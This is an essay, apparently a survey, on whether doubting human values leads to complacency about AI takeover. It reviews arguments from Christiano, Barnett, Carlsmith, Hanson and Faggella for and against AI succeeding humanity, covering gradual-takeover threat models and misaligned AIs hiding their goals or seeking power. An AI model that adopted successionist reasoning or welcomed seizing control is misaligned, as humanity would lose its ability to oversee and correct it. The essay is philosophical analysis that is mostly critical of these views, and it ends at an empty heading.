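# Whether doubting human values breeds complacency about AI takeover

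## What the worry says and the terms it needs

AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, either suddenly or gradually. Much of AI safety research aims to prevent it, and researchers in the field mostly assume that the world would lose something very valuable along with human control. Some people doubt this because humans wage wars, tolerate poverty they could relieve and treat animals badly. Doubt about human values is the view that a human-directed future, whose course humans choose, may not be clearly better than an AI-directed future, whose course AI systems choose. Someone can hold this view without welcoming a takeover.

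Others worry about where the doubt leads. They fear that people who lose confidence in humanity will try less hard to keep AI from taking over, or will end up cheering it on. Written out in full, the reasoning they fear has four steps:

1. Human values are doubtful.
2. So an AI-directed future may be no worse than a human-directed one.
3. So an AI takeover would be a smaller loss than people suppose.
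4. So preventing a takeover deserves less effort.

Each "so" needs a further premise, and people get off at different points.

The first claim is only about humans, while the second compares humans with AI. A low opinion of human conduct does not make it more likely that an AI will behave better. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) outlines the usual argument for pessimism about AI, which is that giving an AI system desirable goals requires solving unsolved technical problems, and that until they are solved, there is little reason to expect its goals to include respect for human flourishing. Bales thinks the wider case for expecting AI to seize power is far from decisive, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. But anyone who accepts the point about goals can think very badly of humanity and still reject the second claim.

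Getting from there to step three takes two assumptions. The first is that a takeover would produce the kind of AI-directed future that seemed tolerable above. People who would like to see well-designed AI in government reject this. They often have a very low opinion of human politicians, but they still regard a seizure of power by AI that kills people or tramples their interests as a disaster. The second assumption is that only the quality of the long-run future counts. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, rejects this, at least by implication. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he grants that humanity has done harm and will do more, but he replies to people who would punish it for this that destruction is "far too great a punishment". Destruction would kill the people alive at the time, whatever came afterwards.

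Someone can accept that the loss would be smaller without concluding that preventing it deserves less effort, since even a reduced loss may be larger than almost any other problem a person could work on. Some also see doubt as a reason for more care. Supporters of a "long reflection", an extended period of collective deliberation before any irreversible choice, want humanity to stay open to the possibility that it is wrong about what matters. A takeover would end that deliberation before it had made progress.

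Some people go the whole way, or further. The Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a gathering, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, for people who think AIs could become our moral superiors. They consider it wrong to hold such machines back, or even to align them with human values, and they would hand the world over even if humans went extinct as a result. They see any effort at prevention, however small, as misdirected. This position barely needs step one, because it rests more on what AI might become than on what humans have done. It also tends to come with conditions. Daniel Faggella, one of its best-known advocates, argues that humans should be willing to let an AI inherit the future only if it is valuable enough to be a "worthy successor".

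### Takeover and misalignment

Bales uses "takeover" for cases where AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He sets aside cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power over everyone else, and cases where AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer understand or shape it. The second kind matters here because doubt about human values may breed complacency most easily when nobody seizes power. The definition at the start therefore also includes gradual takeover.

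A definition of AI takeover that covered only a sudden loss of control would leave out what Critch considers the larger danger. He estimates about a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He gives another 50% to a slower process in which people survive the arrival of AGI and then gradually cede the Earth to it. In this second scenario, companies automate mining, materials, construction, manufacturing, freight and other industries until these can sustain an economy without people. The industries that serve only humans, such as health care and education, wither. Humanity then dies out through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three. These are one person's forecasts, and many researchers would give much lower numbers.

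"Against human wishes" is harder to apply when takeover is gradual. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to willingly tolerate the process and gain power from it until AI replaces them too. This still counts as takeover, because the consent of that minority doesn't make the result something humanity wished for. It would not be takeover if nearly everyone chose it freely and with a fair idea of what it involved.

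"Decisive control" needs some unpacking too. Bales distinguishes three ways in which humans could lose power to AI:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, in the sense that they can get people to do what they otherwise would not.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build decent lives, to find food and shelter, form relationships and so on.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether that influence would have run through a democracy or through a single dictator.

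Disenfranchisement is the closest match to takeover. It could in principle leave people fed, housed and reasonably content, so takeover is different from extinction, although it makes extinction more likely by removing decision-makers who care whether humans survive. A person who hears "takeover" and pictures comfortable retirement will find step three of the chain much easier to accept than a person who pictures mass death. Some disagreements that seem to be about human values are probably about what takeover would involve.

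The definition also doesn't imply that takeover is bad. Bales mostly leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable, and he points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from the loss of democratic control. If takeover were bad by definition, nobody could state or test the doubters' position.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users meant it to have. Takeover concerns power rather than goals, so either can occur without the other. A misaligned chatbot may be far too weak to take over anything. Critch points out that AI systems could also obey their owners perfectly and still help end humanity, if the owners do not much care whether humanity survives. Better techniques for making AI obedient would do little to prevent that.

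### When a lower priority is complacency

Complacency about AI takeover means putting less effort into preventing it than one's own considered beliefs about the stakes would justify. Critics of doubt sometimes miss that, under this definition, someone whose doubts about human values lead them to conclude that less is at stake can put in less effort without being complacent.

A donor who gives half her charitable budget to research on preventing AI takeover spends a year reading about it. She concludes that an AI-directed future would probably be a good deal less bad than she had thought, and she moves some of the money to malaria prevention. She may be wrong about AI, and others can try to show her why, but she is acting on her beliefs, and it would be odd to call her complacent. Her colleague reads the same books and still thinks a takeover would be a catastrophe. Yet he is complacent. He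 puts off his work on preventing one month after month, and when this bothers him, he tells himself, as an excuse, that humans are a bad lot anyway.

So anyone who claims that doubt breeds complacency has to show that doubters do less than their own beliefs call for, not just that their effort has fallen. If their effort matches their beliefs, the complaint can only be that they have the stakes wrong, and that calls for an argument about the stakes. People with no doubts about humanity can be complacent too. Someone who thinks human civilisation is the best thing in the universe, and assumes that the engineers will sort everything out, may be as complacent as anybody.

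The word "considered" leaves room for a subtler worry, that the beliefs themselves are suspect. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit describes cultural evolution as a huge parallel search through possible ideas. People recombine existing ideas, most combinations go nowhere, and occasionally one spreads because it relieves a tension that many people feel. Where the tension is strong enough, he thinks some ideology will emerge to explain it away, and only which one is uncertain. If that is how people come to think that AI replacement would be fine, the donor's position may be less considered than it looks. But Kulveit is proposing a mechanism for how ideas spread, which gives us no way to tell whether a particular doubter reasoned her way to her view or drifted into it.

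### Four attitudes that critics merge

People in this debate tend to conflate four attitudes: doubt about human values, successionism, indifference and support for handover.

Successionism is the view that it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The word comes from Critch's 2024 essay, where he introduced it "for lack of a better term". A successionist in his sense must both foresee that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accept that. He lists six attitudes that can lead a person to this view. Egoists and tribalists care more about their own goals, or their group's, than about humanity. Shortsighted people pursue a near-term goal and ignore what follows. Misanthropes think humanity is harmful or evil. Transhumanists want technology to take life beyond its present human form, and some would sacrifice humanity for that. Some people might accept human extinction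 for the sake of an AI they love, and others see AI systems as humanity's children and think it natural for humanity to give way to them.

Misanthropy is the only item on this list that starts from a low opinion of human beings. An egoist may have no view about human values in general, and a person who thinks of AI as humanity's child may be very fond of humanity. If Critch is roughly right about the sources of successionism, then removing people's doubts about humanity would leave most of those sources in place.

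Critics of successionism have since divided it in two. *Control successionism* is the view that AI rather than humans should steer the future. Its mild form is little more than the expectation that AI will make new kinds of institution possible, perhaps incorruptible ones, and even firm opponents of successionism find this reasonable. Its strong form is the view that humans should not make the decisions about the world's future, or even about their own lives. *Experiential successionism* is the view that AI may replace humans as the beings whose experiences matter, so that a universe containing only AI, with no people or animals, could be as good as ours or better. A person can hold either view without the other. Someone could want AI to rule over a large and happy human population, or want humans to stay in charge until they choose AI descendants over biological children.

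The division matters for the four-step chain because the usual evidence against humanity, such as wars, cruelty and corruption, suggests that humans steer badly but has almost no bearing on whether human joy and pain matter. An argument from human wickedness to the replacement of humans as experiencing beings therefore needs another premise, unrelated to wickedness, for instance that AI minds would have richer experiences.

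Indifference means having no view about replacement, or no interest in the question. Critch's egoists and shortsighted executives mostly fit this description. He counts them as successionists because he is concerned with what people will tolerate, but a person who never thinks about replacement has not judged it acceptable. This matters in practice because an argument that might persuade someone with a view probably won't interest someone without one.

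Handover means deliberately giving aligned AI positions of authority because people expect this to serve human interests. Its supporters see government as a service that helps people live as they wish, and they see no reason in principle why machines should not provide it. Their proposals range from AI soldiers loyal to democracy to an AI president. Some of them work on AI safety, and they object, fairly, when critics lump them in with people who would let humanity die out. Bales borrows an example from the philosophical literature on power. A good basketball coach has a great deal of power over the players, but nobody would say that the coach disempowers them, because they consent to it and it serves their ends. Handover is meant to resemble that. It is a serious question whether it would stay that way once humans could no longer take the authority back, and at that point handover becomes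 hard to tell apart from the mild form of control successionism. The way to distinguish them is by what the authority is for. A supporter of handover wants AI in charge for the sake of humans, and would count it a failure if humans came off worse.

### "People are no angels either"

Suppose a friend tells an engineer at an AI laboratory that she is frightened of AI taking over, and he replies that people can behave badly too.

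He may mean the remark literally. He has read some history and doubts that humans will use the future well, but he goes no further than that first step, and he would still fight a takeover because he has no reason to trust the AI more. Or he may mean that humans have had their turn and something better should replace them, in which case he is a successionist and his friend has good reason to be alarmed. He may not mean much by it, because he has a deadline, finds the subject gloomy and wants to end the conversation. Or he may be thinking of the politicians who would otherwise control the technology and hoping that a carefully built AI would treat people better, in which case he supports handover purely for the sake of human welfare.

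His friend cannot tell from the sentence alone which view he holds. She could find out by asking whether he would mind if there were no humans left in a hundred years, and whether he would try to stop an AI that seized power without anyone's permission. The doubter and the supporter of handover would answer yes to both. The successionist might not mind either outcome, though he might ask which AI it was. The indifferent engineer would probably say he hadn't thought about it. To judge whether her friend is complacent, she would also need to know what he believes is at stake and what he does about it at work.

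This calls for some caution about estimates of how common successionism is. Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are content to cause human extinction for the sake of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. Those statements are far more explicit than the engineer's remark and, if he reported them accurately, leave little room for a charitable reading. But his estimate is an impression of people he knows, without a fixed question or a sample, and a listener who took every "no angels" as a wish to see humanity replaced would arrive at a much higher figure.

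## The case that human control is not clearly better

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has spent years working on how to make AI systems do what people want. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), he considers what to think if that effort fails. An AI that doesn't share human preferences might still do something worthwhile with the universe, and he asks which AIs would. He uses "unaligned" for any AI whose preferences differ from ours, including both misaligned AI and AI that people build knowing it will have goals of its own.

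### Which AIs would be good successors

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a 10% risk of extinction to get an aligned AI. This is a high bar, because if extinction has no value, a good successor must be worth at least nine-tenths as much as an aligned AI.

Christiano distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient, meaning that it can suffer or be wronged, from whether it has preferences whose satisfaction we would regard as good. An AI could have rich experiences and deserve kind treatment while wanting to fill the galaxies with something worthless. For the long-run future, he cares mostly about the preferences. He also doubts that things would go well by accident. If an AI wants to make some object, and those objects happen to be conscious and have pleasant lives, he expects this to add little value, since nobody is trying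 to make the lives good.

In one of Christiano's examples, researchers simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting it when necessary, until it produces intelligent beings slightly less advanced than we are. Then they show these beings the real world and hand it over to them. The beings wouldn't share our preferences, but they might be decent in roughly the way we are. The researchers could test for that by checking whether the beings would take the same chance on a civilisation they had simulated themselves. Christiano finds the golden rule compelling, and if we were inside the simulation, we would want our makers to let us out. One critic objected that the test requires predicting how alien minds behave in situations that would take too much computation to simulate. Christiano thought enough trial runs would probably reveal how they behave. He admits that the strategy is implausible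 as a plan.

He thinks the question matters because alignment may turn out to be too hard, in which case building a good successor on purpose is a possible plan B. People have put very little work into this plan, even compared with alignment, and it might prove much easier. The question is also urgent because it has to be answered before any AI gains control, while most questions in moral philosophy can wait until after advanced AI arrives. At the time, this was his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy.

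In the same essay, Christiano warns against giving AI sympathy it hasn't earned. Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. Christiano replies that it would be just as accurate to compare AI to the corporations we create, and to picture "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe" in pursuit of some strange equivalent of profit. He thinks neither comparison is close to accurate, and he worries that people may settle an enormous question with a crude analogy. One person already reports such sympathy in the discussion of *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk*, writing that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, has become "mind-shaped" enough that they prefer not to make it suffer. They add that this reveals more about them than about the model. By Christiano's distinction, such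 concern might be a reason to treat an AI well, but it is not a reason to give it control of the universe.

### Barnett's argument from total utilitarianism

Matthew Barnett goes further in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), arguing that total utilitarianism gives us no clear reason to expect a human-directed future to be better at all. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare they contain, whoever enjoys it. Welfare consists of conscious experience on the hedonistic version of the theory, and of satisfied preferences on the preference version. Barnett chose total utilitarianism partly because it is fairly popular in the effective altruism movement, where many people make AI risk a priority.

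Aligning an AI with human preferences changes whose preferences get satisfied, which doesn't matter to a total utilitarian. So a total utilitarian would count alignment as good only if it raised welfare in some other way. Barnett considers whether aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create conscious beings.

On consciousness, he starts from the standard picture of a misaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Such a machine could enjoy making them. He thinks a person's longing for a luxury watch is no nobler, and a utilitarian still counts the pleasure of getting one. He also does not believe that consciousness is rare. Many people think that octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests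 that consciousness evolved more than once. Most theories explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that an advanced AI could share. Aligned and misaligned AIs will also have been trained on much the same human data, so it is hard to see why only the aligned ones would be conscious.

One reader traced the opposite intuition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings shaped much early thinking about AI risk. In his model, intelligence is the ability to optimise for goals, and joy, curiosity and friendship are things humans optimise for, not parts of that ability. Someone who accepts this can accept the whole argument about octopuses and still expect a powerful optimiser to feel nothing. The reader thought the model was probably wrong, but worried that a conscious AI workforce might live with a lot of fear and stress. Another participant pointed out that a misaligned AI might not care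 about its own welfare. Christiano's doubt about lucky accidents also applies here, because paperclip makers would be aiming to make paperclips even if they were conscious.

The other possible advantage of alignment is that some humans want there to be more happy beings, and AIs with human preferences would share that wish. Barnett thinks the wish is weak, since few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, which people do less and less, humans mostly create conscious creatures to use them, for instance as meat. Common moral views can even conflict with total utilitarianism. Most people want to leave wild habitats alone, while a total utilitarian might prefer to cover them with data centres full of happy AIs. An AI less attached to nature might build those data centres, while one faithful to human wishes would leave the habitats as they are.

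Barnett also expects people with aligned AI to spend their new wealth mainly on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs producing those goods were conscious would then depend on whether conscious workers were more efficient, as it would in an economy of misaligned AIs. Since misaligned AIs would probably absorb many human moral concepts in training, they might end up as utilitarian as humans, or more so. He concludes that alignment could be good or bad on total utilitarian grounds.

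Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated Barnett at length, disagrees about where the value would come from. He expects most of it to come from people who set out to create value, rather than as a by-product of consumption, and he thinks that people who reflect seriously will become more altruistic. Even a small minority could matter a great deal. If altruists controlled 1% of all resources, and resources yielded a thousand times more welfare when used for that purpose, the altruists would produce about ten times as much welfare as everyone else combined. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why, even if most humans are not utilitarians, Barnett still has to show that misaligned AIs would include as many altruists or would do as much good without them.

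Barnett answered that he has no strong opinion about where most of the value would come from, and he withdrew an earlier comment that suggested otherwise. He said his point was that AI consumption and human consumption look much the same to a utilitarian. That may be true, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's objection, which is about deliberate effort.

### Partiality, aliens and some rough numbers

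Barnett suspects that much of the resistance to his argument comes from attachment to humanity. He asked his Twitter followers about admitting immigrants through a portal from three societies in another universe: humans very like us, people who care only about their families, and people who care only about making paperclips. In the early results, they were much happier to admit the first group, and he could see no defensible reason for this preference except partiality.

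Greenblatt said he would be about equally happy with humans like us and with aliens who differ from us in almost every way but have something like our concepts of morality, altruism, pleasure and pain. He would be quite unhappy with humans who had inherited an unshakeable desire for paperclips. If that is his real preference, it has little to do with species. Barnett still calls it partiality, because he thinks people have no good grounds for expecting AIs to be less thoughtful than aliens. AI developers train their systems on human data and try to make them helpful and kind, whereas aliens would have no such connection to us.

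Greenblatt estimates that a universe under alien control would have 50–90% of the value of one under human control, and that a universe under AIs that have taken over would have 10–30%. The takeover matters to his second estimate because he expects to think better of AIs that have long-term goals and don't seize power.

Barnett also gave numbers, but warned that he hadn't thought about them much. If an aligned AI tomorrow is worth 100, he values an aligned AI in a century at 50, a misaligned AI tomorrow at 15, and a misaligned AI in a century at 25. These figures reflect everything he cares about, including the people alive now and their communities, much of which will be gone in a hundred years. His low values for misaligned AI are striking because he finds it plausibly neutral on total utilitarian grounds. His 15 falls within Greenblatt's range for a takeover, and Greenblatt wondered whether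 the two of them now had only minor disagreements.

Barnett's opposition to delay also depends heavily on his optimism about alignment. On his figures, waiting a century for a guaranteed aligned AI would be worthwhile if the chance of alignment tomorrow were below about 41%. Barnett thinks alignment will probably be fairly easy, so he would rather not wait. Someone who shared all his values but expected alignment to be hard could reach the opposite conclusion.

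### What would change Barnett's mind

Another participant argued that we more or less know that humans are conscious and have moral values with the potential for good, but we don't yet know this about AI. Barnett called this an odd asymmetry. He said that humans have a long and unflattering record, so AI should be compared with people as they actually are. In an essay on handing the future to AI, the research organisation Forethought argues similarly that the default future is likely to be far from ideal and that a handoff only has to be better than that.

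The participant expected humanity to do better in time, for instance by ending factory farming, and asked whether this would set a higher standard for AI. Barnett agreed that it would. He would be open to seeing humans as especially valuable from a total utilitarian perspective if he thought their values would improve greatly with enormous wealth and advanced technology. It would not be enough for humans to reflect a little on their values. They would have to be more likely than misaligned AIs to reflect, and to reflect well, because many of the things that might improve human values could also improve an AI's.

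This concession makes much of the dispute about forecasting rather than ethics. Factory farming and war happened under scarcity and rivalry, with little time to think, so they are weaker evidence about how people would act if they had everything they needed and centuries to deliberate. But nobody has observed people in those conditions, so the expectation that they would be wise is also a guess.

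Some replies try to avoid relying on the forecast. One reader argued that total utilitarians should support alignment even if they consider it neutral, because it preserves the option of letting AIs fill the universe with good lives if it turns out that they would. Barnett answered that this arbitrarily favours the human species. He sees the choice as between two kinds of replacement, because if people delay AI, they will die of old age and the next generation will replace them. Greenblatt added that an option is worth keeping only if whoever holds it will use it well. The argument for keeping options open therefore has little force for someone who expects nothing from human judgement, though it has some for anyone who thinks people can sometimes be persuaded.

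Another reply is that even someone who prefers misaligned AI's values to human values would do better to work on improving AI values than to speed up AI. Greenblatt estimates that speeding up AI by a year increases the available cosmic resources by about one part in ten billion, which is tiny compared with the difference that good or bad values could make. Barnett asks how anyone can know that today's work will still influence values in billions of years. He thinks that if the effects of alignment work fade over time, its short-term benefits should be compared with those of faster progress.

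### If small differences in values are ruinous

Barnett thinks a misaligned AI might not be so different from us. Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) starts from the opposite assumption, common in arguments for AI risk, that even small differences can ruin the future. Yudkowsky calls human value "fragile" in this sense. Without boredom, the future might be a single perfect experience repeated forever, and without the wish for contact with reality, people might spend eternity in machines that feed them pleasant illusions.

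Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning using an idea called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong measure of how good an outcome is can mostly agree with the true measure across familiar outcomes. A very powerful optimiser searches a much larger space and picks whatever scores highest on the wrong measure. If the two measures no longer agree in that larger space, the outcome it picks may be no better than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because someone still has to show when and why the measures would stop agreeing.

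He points out that the reasoning applies to any optimiser whose values are slightly off, and that people's values differ. Some of his friends would be content with endless bliss or with life in an experience machine, futures that Yudkowsky regards as worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, read the same blogs and think in similar ways. But given unlimited power, the first group would aim for a universe full of bliss and the second for an empty one. Many people mainly want good things for themselves and their families, which puts them in conflict even when they have no philosophical disagreement.

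The usual reply is that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky argues that an agent can learn from evidence that its beliefs are false, but that evidence won't correct its values, so an AI that reflects on its goals could end up with almost any goals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, predicts that the first artificial minds will be messy and that their behaviour will depend on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts, and Carlsmith observes that human minds look rather similar.

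Taken to its limit, the reasoning implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, and not even themselves once a good book or a bout of indigestion has slightly changed what they care about. The "deeper atheism" of the title is this distrust of all values except one's own at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one filled with paperclips.

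Anyone who accepts the standard argument for AI risk but trusts other humans with great power has to explain why small differences in values are harmless among humans but ruinous in an AI. There may well be an explanation, since humans share bodies, genes and upbringing in a way that AIs do not. But if those similarities are enough, then value is less fragile than the argument's proponents claimed, and some AIs might also be similar enough to trust.

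Carlsmith suggests that the danger lies partly in letting any agent become a dictator who optimises the whole universe. Humans have always had differing values, and they live together partly through checks and balances, so they don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. Carlsmith disagrees with people who conclude from this that a world with many competing AIs would be safe. AI might destroy the existing balance of power, and a world shared between staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers could still have no humans in it. He concludes that good values need at least enough power behind them to protect them.

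One reader objected that if powerful beings with different values are a threat, population growth must be a threat too, since every new person has their own values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet eight billion people are probably better off than 800 million would be. This is evidence against the claim that any new agent with different values is bad for us. Carlsmith's claim is narrower. He expects people to fare badly if nearly all power belongs to agents who are indifferent to them, and the reader agreed with that.

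### What each concludes about preventing takeover

Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if people knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because an aligned AI gives humanity more time to think before making an irreversible choice. He is unsure which AIs deserve the future, and treats that uncertainty as a reason for humans to keep control while they find out.

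Carlsmith sympathizes with the fear of AI takeover but is wary of the usual argument for that fear. Since he thinks it would be catastrophic for any agent to become dictator of the universe, his doubts about humans are another reason to prevent takeovers, including human ones. Greenblatt also favours preventing AI takeover, though he says he is partly deferring to others and might later decide that giving AIs more sensible values is a better use of effort.

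Barnett supports alignment work but opposes substantial delay, because people alive today might die while waiting for AI to cure ageing. He considers alignment roughly neutral for total utilitarians but clearly good for anyone who cares about the people alive today, as he does. It is also good for anyone who wants to preserve the human species for its own sake, a view he rejects as speciesist because it gives beings less weight merely for belonging to another species. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. If welfare has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only small risks, unless AI also greatly extends life, which is the exception Barnett relies on.

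He also thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely. He expects misaligned AIs to seek legal rights and trade with humans, and in *Consider granting AIs freedom* he argues that such rights would give them less reason to deceive people about their goals. If he is right, offering AIs a better alternative to takeover may be the best protection against it.

A reader who thanked Barnett for his 2024 essay took the doubt further than he did, writing that misaligned AI "not being clearly bad" was one reason for moving from AI safety to animal welfare.

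## The case for AI as humanity's rightful successor

Barnett concluded only that misaligned AI might do about as well as humans by total utilitarian standards, but successionists go further. Some think AI could make far better use of the future than people could. Others think AI has a claim to the future as humanity's offspring, whether or not it would do better. Their arguments start from different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

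### AI as humanity's descendants

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described future intelligent machines as our children. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while and then fade away, as ageing parents do.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar claim and means it literally. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, takes the word "descendant" from the general theory of Darwinian selection, in which evolution through DNA is only a special case. Selection can happen wherever things tend to cause later things that resemble them and share the same tendency. Those later things are descendants, whatever they are made of. Hanson thinks culture has been the main driver of human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years, so a person who passes a habit on to a stranger already has a descendant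 in this sense.

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A thing's descendants are the later things that it causes to resemble it, including in their tendency to produce more of the same.
2. AI systems are inheriting human culture, so they are our descendants.
3. Evolved creatures indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and are wary of rivals living alongside them, even very similar ones.
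4. So people should indulge future AIs and not fear them as rivals.

Hanson accepts the implications of this very broad definition. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are descendants too, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with the kicker and soon stop moving. A novel is a descendant of its author, and so are the novels of writers it influences. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and seem likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He expects advanced AI to do well by these standards. It is already inheriting nearly everything in our culture that it can, and it is becoming able to inherit more. It won't inherit our DNA, but he regards DNA as a temporary way of encoding behaviour.

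Even if Hanson is right that the word "descendants" covers AI, it is unclear why descent in his sense should matter morally. One of his readers objected that people care about particular people they know, and about humanity because of shared traits such as the capacity for human-like experience, but rarely about descendants as such. Another pointed out that instinct and tradition make people care about their biological children but not about AI, and that using the same word for both doesn't change this.

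Hanson mostly answers a different complaint, that he is using "descendant" as a metaphor. He comes closest to answering the moral question when he lists what makes a descendant worth indulging, and much of that list concerns how far a lineage will extend our influence. For instance, he suggests that a computer virus would be a potentially more valuable descendant if it could change the copies it spreads, because its line might last longer, but hardly anyone would think they owed that virus anything.

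The argument also gives little support to an AI takeover, even by Hanson's standards. Our children and grandchildren are descendants too, and an AI that killed them would do badly on his test of harm to other descendants. Hanson classes future AIs as descendants rather than coexisting rivals, but an AI that seized power in the near future would be both, because it would live alongside the people it took power from. His account of evolved creatures gives people as much reason to be wary of such an AI as to indulge it.

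A more modest version of the argument doesn't involve replacing humans. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that creating such offspring could make human lives more meaningful. By artificial offspring he means constructed beings with a mix of human-like and non-human-like qualities, such as robots with artificial intelligence. One of his reasons is that they could provide a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after we die. Someone could agree with Danaher and still want humans to share the future with their artificial offspring, just as parents can live alongside their children.

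### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella's argument depends on what an AI would be worth, regardless of its ancestry. He thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future course of life instead of humanity. He said this in connection with an early gathering on the subject, held in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. According to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", as opposed to AGI that serves forever as humanity's tool.

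He describes consciousness as the capacity for experience and moral value. He compares it to a flame and thinks it may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries the flame now, but he thinks it may not be the best carrier. If an AI could spread it much further, and create kinds of bliss and value that humans can't imagine, he thinks humans should let it.

Faggella has named consciousness and autopoiesis as the two traits that would make a successor worthy. Autopoiesis is a term from biology for a system's ability to produce and maintain itself, but he uses it to mean the ability to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience. A brilliant machine with no inner life would not qualify, nor would a conscious machine stuck forever in one pleasant state. By his own criteria, he has no reason to welcome a takeover by just any AI. He has called the present race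 to build AGI reckless and warned that humanity may not be ready for what it is building.

Others who are open to AI successors also set conditions. Faggella's podcast episode *Martin Rees*, subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", is an interview with the British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, who sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* that he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. He isn't sure that millions of instances of a model running at once would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He also cares whether AIs would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to build better paperclip machines, but he doubts that every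 goal would also lead to art, philosophy and curiosity.

These lists overlap but differ, which raises the question of who decides what counts as worthy. The Vox writer who reported on Faggella's later symposium objects that nothing is valuable from a cosmic vantage point, because value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. Faggella answers that people could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". That is a fair reply to someone who thinks only humans can matter, but it doesn't settle who should judge. His own definition seems to leave that to people, since it depends on what they would gladly prefer. If that means people in general, the Vox writer expects the average person to find the successionists' answers repugnant.

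Faggella does at least seem to expect the public to get involved. On the podcast London Futurists, he discussed a "political singularity", the moment when the public realises that whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and if so under what conditions, has become the most important political question. But even if the public agreed on the conditions, someone would have to check whether a particular AI met them. There is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, and a misaligned AI seeking power would have a strong incentive to appear worthy.

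### The symposium in New York

In September 2025 Faggella presented his argument at another Worthy Successor symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences. The event was invitation-only, and Vox's reporter could attend only if the article named nobody except keynote speakers. According to Vox's article of 28 May 2026, Faggella told the audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. He asked them to consider some "unpolite, uncouth" possibilities, beginning with the idea that humanity might not be the best carrier of the flame, and they applauded loudly.

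Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, dissented. He said he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing" and insisted that this option existed. Faggella called him brave for coming and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Carson's remark also challenges Faggella's argument. Faggella compares an advanced AI with humanity as the carrier of the flame, but if AI can remain a tool, he should instead compare it with humans who have advanced AI to help them. Such humans might spread conscious life through the universe themselves, or cure many of their own failings first. Faggella would have to show that an independent successor would do so much better than they would that it was worth giving up control. He could answer that a sufficiently intelligent AI won't remain a tool for long, but that prediction doesn't show that losing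 control would be good.

The guests also wanted different things. The transhumanists hoped to preserve some version of humanity by greatly extending lives, enhancing minds and eventually uploading them to computers. The posthumanists wanted humanity to give rise to descendants that leave it behind altogether. A biologist told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then take control of its own evolution, and so of ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through.

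A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived. Because AI is trained on human text, he thought the human spirit would live on in some sense, and he was "okay with it" on "the cosmic level". This is close to Hanson's argument from cultural inheritance, but a claim about the human spirit needs more than inheritance to support it. A library also preserves what people wrote, but it wouldn't make up for the loss of its readers. An AI could do so only if it had experiences or did something worthwhile, and its training data alone can't show that.

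### Impartiality between humans and AI

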